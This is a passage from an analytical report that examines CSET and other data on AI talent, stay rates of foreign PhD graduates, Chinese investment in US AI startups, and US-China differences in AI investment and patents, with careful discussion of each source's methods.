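Another published figure, 97,000 for 2024, covers all fields, so it isn't directly comparable with the brief's 69,519 for STEM. If the same 79 percent share were in STEM, it would mean about 77,000. The 2025 projection is still untested because the official comparison stops at 2022 for China.

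### Who counts as a leading researcher?

Foreign graduates are even more common among top AI researchers than among recipients of American doctorates in general. In CSET's *Voices of Innovation* (2023), Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were "foreign-born or foreign-educated". People often shorten this to "born abroad", but the figure also includes researchers who were born in the United States and educated abroad.

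Abdulla and Chahal made three lists of the top 100 researchers at US institutions, based on AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The lists ranked people by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Because many people appeared on more than one list, the lists contained 217 researchers in total. Abdulla and Chahal then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for a birthplace, high school or university degree outside the United States, and found at least one of these for 152 people, or 70 percent. The share of immigrants could be somewhat lower, because an American with a master's degree from Oxford would be counted, or somewhat higher, because they left out anyone whose background was unclear. The most common countries of origin were China, with 50 researchers, and India, with 14.

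This definition of "leading" favors people with long careers and large laboratories. The most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, too many for one person to write alone. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired, and 94 percent were men. Most of the foreigners had probably arrived before 2010, so the finding reflects the immigration system of that time more than today's.

The three measures also identify different kinds of researcher. Of the 100 most cited, 61 worked in industry, while 74 percent of the whole group had worked mainly at universities. A list based only on paper counts would miss many of the researchers who produced the most influential company research.

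Abdulla and Chahal report that 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group still had a US affiliation in September 2022. The study's design somewhat inflates that figure because only papers written at US institutions counted toward the rankings. Even an excellent researcher who left in 2013 would have had little chance of making the list. The 87 percent also includes people who held a second post abroad. Among those on the h-index list, 73 percent worked only for US institutions.

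### How many foreign graduates stay?

CSET's best-known figure on where talent goes after training comes from an issue brief rather than a Data Brief. In *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) found that 77 percent of the roughly 178,000 international students who earned STEM doctorates in the United States from 2000 to 2015 were living in the country in February 2017. This stay rate was 90 percent for Chinese citizens, 87 percent for Indian citizens and 66 percent for graduates from other countries. In computer science and mathematics, it was 76 percent.

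The data come from an NSF survey of people with American doctorates. Graduates who have moved abroad are harder to reach, and if they answer less often, the survey overestimates the share who stayed. For example, if leavers answered at four-fifths the rate of stayers and nobody corrected for it, a reported stay rate of 77 percent would mean a true rate of 73 percent. Corrigan and colleagues first used the 2019 survey, then went back to the 2017 one after the NSF warned that non-response among graduates abroad might have biased the newer results. Both surveys gave an overall stay rate of about 77 percent, which is mildly reassuring, but they could share the same bias.

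The 77 percent also combines people who had had 17 years to leave with people who had had less than two. Newer data better show how the stay rate changes with time. In NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), 73 percent of 2017 to 2019 graduates were still in the country in 2023, about five years after graduating, as were 68 percent of 2012 to 2014 graduates, about ten years after graduating. These figures include social scientists, only about half of whom stay. Without them, the rates are roughly 77 and 70 percent.

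Both sources cover the graduates of 2012 to 2014. In Corrigan and colleagues' yearly figures, about 80 percent of them were in the country in 2017, ten points more than in 2023. The two sources define international graduates slightly differently, so the size of the drop is approximate, but it suggests a fair number left after their first few years. Chinese graduates still stay at high rates, 83 percent after five years and 85 percent after ten.

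Stated plans are a less reliable guide. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020), another issue brief, uses a survey that nearly every new doctorate holder completes. The survey largely avoids the non-response problem, but it asks only where people intend to live in the following year. In 2017, 87 percent of international graduates in computer science and 79 percent in mathematics planned to stay in the United States. Five years after graduation, 75 percent of the 2017 to 2019 graduates in the two fields combined were still there.

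Publication records can show where graduates work without a survey. For *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 800,000 American STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019, matched the graduates to their later papers, and used the affiliations on those papers to see where they worked. About 10 percent had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. Among graduates who had worked on AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left within 15 years.

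The 75 percent stay rate implied by that 25 percent does not confirm CSET's 77 percent, because Shvadron and colleagues also include American citizens, who make up more than half of graduates and mostly stay. They found that the share of a class that leaves is about a quarter of its foreign share within five years and about half within 15. If everyone who left were foreign, the stay rate for foreigners would be about 75 percent after five years and 50 percent after 15.

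The five-year figure fits the surveys well, but the 15-year figure of 50 percent is far below the 73 percent that Corrigan and colleagues found for the graduates of 2000 to 2003. The 50 percent is too low because some of the people who left were Americans. Shvadron and colleagues also count only people with at least five linked papers, so someone who joins an American company and stops publishing drops out of the data. They consider their results consistent with the surveys, but the gap at 15 years is large, and missing survey answers from graduates abroad could well explain part of it. CSET's 77 percent is probably a little too high as a long-run stay rate, though it is unclear by how much.

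The United States also keeps some of the benefit when these scientists leave. American patent holders make about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to the work the scientists publish before leaving, and about 50 percent of the citations to what they publish afterward. The destination country's share rises only from 2 to 10 percent.

### Chinese AI researchers

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a small group. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up 100 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. All had undergraduate degrees from China and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere.

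Sheehan and Zhuang looked everyone up, so non-response isn't a problem. The sample is small, though, and given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. A rate in that range is still hard to reconcile with a mass return to China, especially since these were years of visa restrictions, espionage investigations and pandemic travel bans.

A head count also treats all departures alike. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Losing ten researchers out of 100 may matter a great deal if one of them starts a leading competitor.

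A stay rate also doesn't count people who never came. In 2019, 56 percent of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees were at US institutions and 37 percent were at Chinese ones. By 2022, researchers of Chinese origin had grown from 29 percent of the authors sampled to nearly half. Yet the share of all authors at US institutions had fallen from 59 percent to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 percent to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that more Chinese researchers are choosing to stay in China. This fits the growth in Chinese doctoral programs. The United States could keep nearly everyone who arrives and still lose its advantage if fewer people came, so arrivals deserve at least as much attention as the stay rate.

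### Where employers want AI workers

Of the leading researchers in *Voices of Innovation*, 62 percent worked at ten institutions between 2010 and 2021, including 38 people at Google. Of the 87 who stayed in the group Sheehan and Zhuang studied, 41 now work at companies and 40 are professors.

Most people who work with AI aren't on any such list. CSET's *AI and Industry* (May 2021) studies them through job postings, alongside media coverage, and *AI Hubs in the United States* studies them by location. CSET has since added a tool, PATHWISE, that also covers hiring and location.

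Job postings are a useful check on media coverage because a company that advertises for a machine-learning engineer has at least decided that it wants one, while a news story may reflect only an executive's enthusiasm. Postings also appear quickly and usually name a place and a set of skills, so they can show which industries and cities are starting to look for AI workers long before a new degree program produces graduates.

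Job postings are much worse at measuring how many AI workers there are. One advertisement may cover ten openings or none, and a company that can't fill a job may post it repeatedly, so a shortage of workers can look like growth. Postings don't show who got the job or where that person trained. They also miss existing employees who start using AI without changing jobs and people recruited through personal contacts, probably including many of the top researchers discussed above. Employers can also add "AI" to a job description to attract applicants, so postings may reflect the same news hype they are meant to check.

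## What do the briefs show about AI investment, companies and patents?

American AI companies raise many times more private money than Chinese ones, and investors based in China have probably supplied little of the American companies' money. China is ahead in AI patents, at least by number.

### Chinese investors, measured four ways

*From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold, 2021) examined where the investors in leading American AI startups were based. Some US officials feared that a Chinese investor could use a stake in a startup to gain access to its technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, had gained power over minority stakes in 2018. A national commission on AI wanted the committee to see every Chinese or Russian investment in an AI company.

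Kagan and colleagues drew their sample from the 2019 and 2020 editions of two lists, CB Insights' top 100 AI startups and Forbes' most promising American AI companies. They kept the 177 companies that had their headquarters in the United States, were not publicly traded, had no more than 5,000 employees and appeared in Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding. For comparison, they used 151 top startups outside AI from lists by LinkedIn, Forbes and AngelList, as well as all 3,029 American startups that Crunchbase tagged as AI.

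They then used Crunchbase records from September 2020 to link each startup to its funding rounds and to the investors in them. A round is one occasion on which a company raises money, often from several investors at once. Debt, grants and crowdfunding did not count. The same records give four quite different impressions of Chinese involvement:

| Measure | Top US AI startups | Top US non-AI startups | All US AI startups |
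|---|---|---|---|
| Investors based in China or Hong Kong | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Startups with at least one such investor | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Funding rounds with at least one | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Money raised in those rounds | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The 5 percent becomes 20 percent because the roughly 50 Chinese investors spread their investments widely. None backed more than four of the 177 startups.

The 15 percent is the share of funding raised in rounds with a Chinese investor, not the share that Chinese investors contributed. Top AI startups raised $21 billion in total, about $3 billion of it in such rounds. If a Chinese fund puts $2 million into a $100 million round, this measure counts the whole $100 million. CSET counts whole rounds because, as ETO explains, investors rarely disclose how much each of them contributed. The 15 percent is therefore the most that the known Chinese investors could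 have contributed, and their real share is probably far lower.

Rounds with a Chinese investor were also larger, averaging about $54 million against $29 million for the others, so they made up 8 percent of rounds but 15 percent of the money. Larger rounds have room for more investors, so they are more likely to include one from China. The share of money was also 15 percent among top startups outside AI, so this measure is not evidence of a special Chinese interest in AI.

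### Interest in AI, or in successful startups?

Kagan and colleagues concluded that Chinese investors were more likely to invest in AI startups than in other industries. They tested this with logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a startup had any Chinese investor, and Poisson regression for counts, such as how many it had. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives when researchers run many tests.

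The brief's endnotes support only part of the conclusion. Being on a top list helped predict whether a startup had a Chinese investor, but focusing on AI did not. The main text treats the gap between 20 and 13 percent as a sign of disproportionate interest in AI, and one endnote calls it significant. But in a simple comparison of the two percentages, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The main text also calls the 8 percent of rounds "significantly higher" than the 6 percent for other top startups, while another endnote reports no significant difference.

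AI focus did predict how many Chinese investors a startup had, but three companies account for about two-fifths of the links between Chinese investors and top AI startups. Pony.ai had 13 Chinese investors, TuSimple had ten and Kneron had five. Only 11 of the 35 or so top AI startups with a Chinese investor had more than one. Pony.ai started in both China and California, and the other two split their operations between China and the United States. The finding may therefore reflect a few companies based in both countries more than a broad Chinese move into American AI.

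Of the American investors in top AI startups, 49 percent were in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with 40 percent for other top startups, and 95 percent of the AI startups had at least one Bay Area investor. New York investors made up 18 percent of American investors in the top AI startups and 23 percent in the others.

### The whole market in 2019

Five months earlier, Zachary Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang of CSET had measured private-market investment in AI worldwide in *Tracking AI Investment* (September 2020), a full report rather than a Data Brief. Private-market investment is the equity money that unlisted companies raise through venture capital, private equity or acquisition. Disclosed investment came to nearly $40 billion in 2019, across more than 3,100 deals. US companies received $25.2 billion of it, or 64 percent.

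The report attaches a confidence level to each finding. Arnold and colleagues had moderate to high confidence that the United States had the largest market, and moderate confidence that Chinese investors played a minor role abroad. They had only low to moderate confidence that Chinese investors abroad chose the same kinds of AI company as everyone else. This last finding is the most relevant to fears about technology transfer, but it is also the least certain.

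Disclosed Chinese investors took part in 2 percent of investments in US AI companies in 2019, down from a peak of 5 percent in 2016. *From China to San Francisco* pools investment rounds from many years, so it can't show this decline. Its percentages also aren't directly comparable with these because it counts acquisitions as well.

### Deals without a price

Many companies announce a deal without disclosing its value. These deals typically make up around 40 percent of the total, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), a chart page built on CSET's data. CSET replaces each missing value with the median for similar deals, as Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) describes.

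If five comparable deals were worth $5 million, $8 million, $10 million, $20 million and $400 million, CSET would assign a sixth deal with no disclosed price the median, $10 million, rather than the average, $89 million. Using the median keeps one very large deal from inflating every estimate, but it underestimates any very large deal whose price is undisclosed. The estimates could also be too high, because companies have more reason to announce large sums than small ones.

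Including the estimates widens the gap between American and Chinese investment. In Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, Arnold reports that they raise the American total for 2019 from $25.2 billion to $47.5 billion, but the Chinese total only from $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion.

In some fields, the United States has a substantial lead only when estimates are added to the disclosed deals. From 2015 to 2019, companies in security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition, raised $6.1 billion in disclosed deals in the United States and $5.6 billion in China. With estimates included, the figures are $11.8 billion and $5.8 billion.

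### How large is the gap now?

Stanford HAI's AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

| Source | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019, disclosed deals | $25.2 billion | $5.4 billion | 4.6 to 1 |
| CSET, 2019, with estimates | $47.5 billion | $7.2 billion | 6.6 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

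The last row uses a different method. CSET's Country Activity Tracker, which now runs through 2025, relies on Crunchbase, includes acquisitions, estimates missing values and defines an AI company broadly. Stanford uses another commercial database, Quid, includes only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, and counts acquisitions separately. In 2025, acquisitions came to $214 billion worldwide, on top of $345 billion of private investment. The two sources would therefore give different totals even if both were accurate.

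These differences probably don't explain why the ratio is so much higher in 2025. In CSET's data for 2019, including acquisitions lowered China's share, and so did including estimates, so Stanford's narrower measure should, if anything, make the American lead look smaller. The gap also widened fast in Stanford's own data, where American investment grew by 160 percent in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32 percent. That implies a ratio of about 12 to 1 in 2024.

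A few very large deals account for part of the widening gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single deal in 2025, more than three times the Chinese total. Without that deal, the ratio of American to Chinese investment would be about 20 to 1. The United States had 12 times as many newly funded companies as China.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only venture capital. In the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), US companies drew $194 billion, or 75 percent of the world total, compared with 83 percent in Stanford's data. The OECD also estimates how much investors in each country supplied, which gives a better upper limit on Chinese investment in US companies than the full value of funding rounds that included Chinese investors. Investors in China put $17.2 billion into AI companies worldwide. Even if all of it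 had gone to US companies, it would have been 9 percent of what they raised.

Chinese fundraising has since picked up. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) reports that Chinese AI startups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than Stanford's figure for all of 2025. The worldwide total for the quarter was $255.5 billion, so China's share was still around 6 percent.

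### Money that private-market data leave out

CSET's investment series and Stanford's private-investment figure both leave out what Google and Microsoft spend on their own research and data centers. In November 2025, Google announced a $40 billion plan for data centers and AI infrastructure in Texas, about as much as all the disclosed investment CSET found worldwide in 2019. CSET's series also leaves out debt and government grants. A separate CSET Data Brief covers more than 200,000 US government grants for AI research.

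Leaving out government money probably understates China's total the most. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn returns and advance its priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $132 billion in private investment that Stanford counts in China from 2013 to 2025. Adding the guidance funds does not close the gap with American companies, which raised $757 billion over those 13 years, but a ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the difference in the two countries' overall AI spending.

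### What six large companies publish

The investment data omit the largest technology companies, so CSET has studied them through their research. One Data Brief compares a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. People often group the six together as "AI companies", but CSET found that they concentrate on very different subfields.

The brief also argues that American companies may be neglecting research the country needs to compete with authoritarian governments. None of the six companies appeared to prioritize few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples), federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners), learning in simulation, interpretability or fairness. The reasoning is presumably that authoritarian states can collect personal data more freely, so democracies gain more from methods that need less of it.

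Papers are weak evidence for that argument. CSET acknowledges that companies may not publish work that will become valuable intellectual property, so a company could be secretly working on a topic that is missing from its papers. The rankings in CSET's *Identifying AI-Related Companies* show that relying on a single measure can be misleading. Apple came fifth in hiring recent PhDs from top American AI programs, but was not in the top ten for AI papers, top conference papers or patents. IBM was seventh in hiring and first in patents.

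The size of the dataset is also unclear. ExecutiveBiz's *Think Tank Examines Private Sector AI Research Priorities* says CSET analyzed 270,802 AI publications from the six companies. That would be a tenth of the 2.71 million AI papers that CSET's classifier later found worldwide, which is hard to believe. The number may instead cover all papers in the research areas where the companies publish.

In May 2026, ETO archived its dataset on the research, patents and hiring of hundreds of companies. ETO no longer updates it, so newer comparisons of this kind will be harder to make from CSET's data.

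### Who patents computer vision?

Applying for a patent costs money, so an application suggests that someone expects the idea to be worth something. *Patent Landscape for Computer Vision* (Rodriguez, Toney and Flagg, 2020) used patents to see whether China's strength in computer vision research extended to commercial uses. In 2016, China had 1,609 computer vision patent documents and the United States had 3,736. By 2019, China had 14,545 and the United States 10,713. Computer vision made up 37 percent of Chinese AI patents and 23 percent of American ones.

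The two countries also differ in who files patents. Of the 100 organizations with the most computer vision patents in China, 65 were universities, compared with three in the United States. For AI as a whole, the numbers were 65 and one. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that an American academic may regard a joint project as open science while a Chinese partner sees it as the basis for a patent. They also say that universities lead computer vision patenting in China, but a count of organizations doesn't establish this, because a few companies at the top of the list could hold more patents than dozens of universities below them.

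The brief counts documents rather than inventions. If an office publishes an application in 2017 and grants the patent in 2019, one invention produces two documents. ETO now counts patent families, which group all the documents for one invention across countries, and assigns each family to the year and patent office of its first filing. This prevents double counting, but the data still show only where people file, not who the filers are.

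Recent counts are even less complete for patents than for papers. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, and ETO warns that some offices take years to release data. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the 2019 figures in the computer vision brief are mostly applications, so many of those ideas had not yet passed examination.

An applicant who expects an invention to sell abroad has to file there too, which means paying for translation and another set of fees. Relatively few Chinese patents are also filed abroad, which is one reason analysts doubt that China's lead in patents means an equal lead in valuable inventions. CSET's *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer from the same month as the computer vision brief, reports that 90 percent of applications at the Chinese patent office were domestic, compared with 48 percent at the American one. Those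 percentages don't show how many Chinese inventions are filed abroad, but they do mean that a count by office credits the United States with many foreign inventions. China's lead over American inventors may therefore be larger than such a count suggests.

China's lead in the number of AI patents does not depend on pending applications. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a classifier with 97 percent precision and 91 percent recall and applied it only to patents granted through 2023. They still found that China had passed the United States in recent annual counts.

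The same study offers some evidence that most of these patents are not worthless. According to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford research center on China's economy, stock markets in both China and the United States value AI patents more highly than other patents, including AI patents held by Chinese universities and state-owned companies. The comparison is with other patents from the same country, so it doesn't show that Chinese AI patents are as valuable as American ones. Chinese AI inventors also cite leading American research far more than American inventors cite Chinese research.
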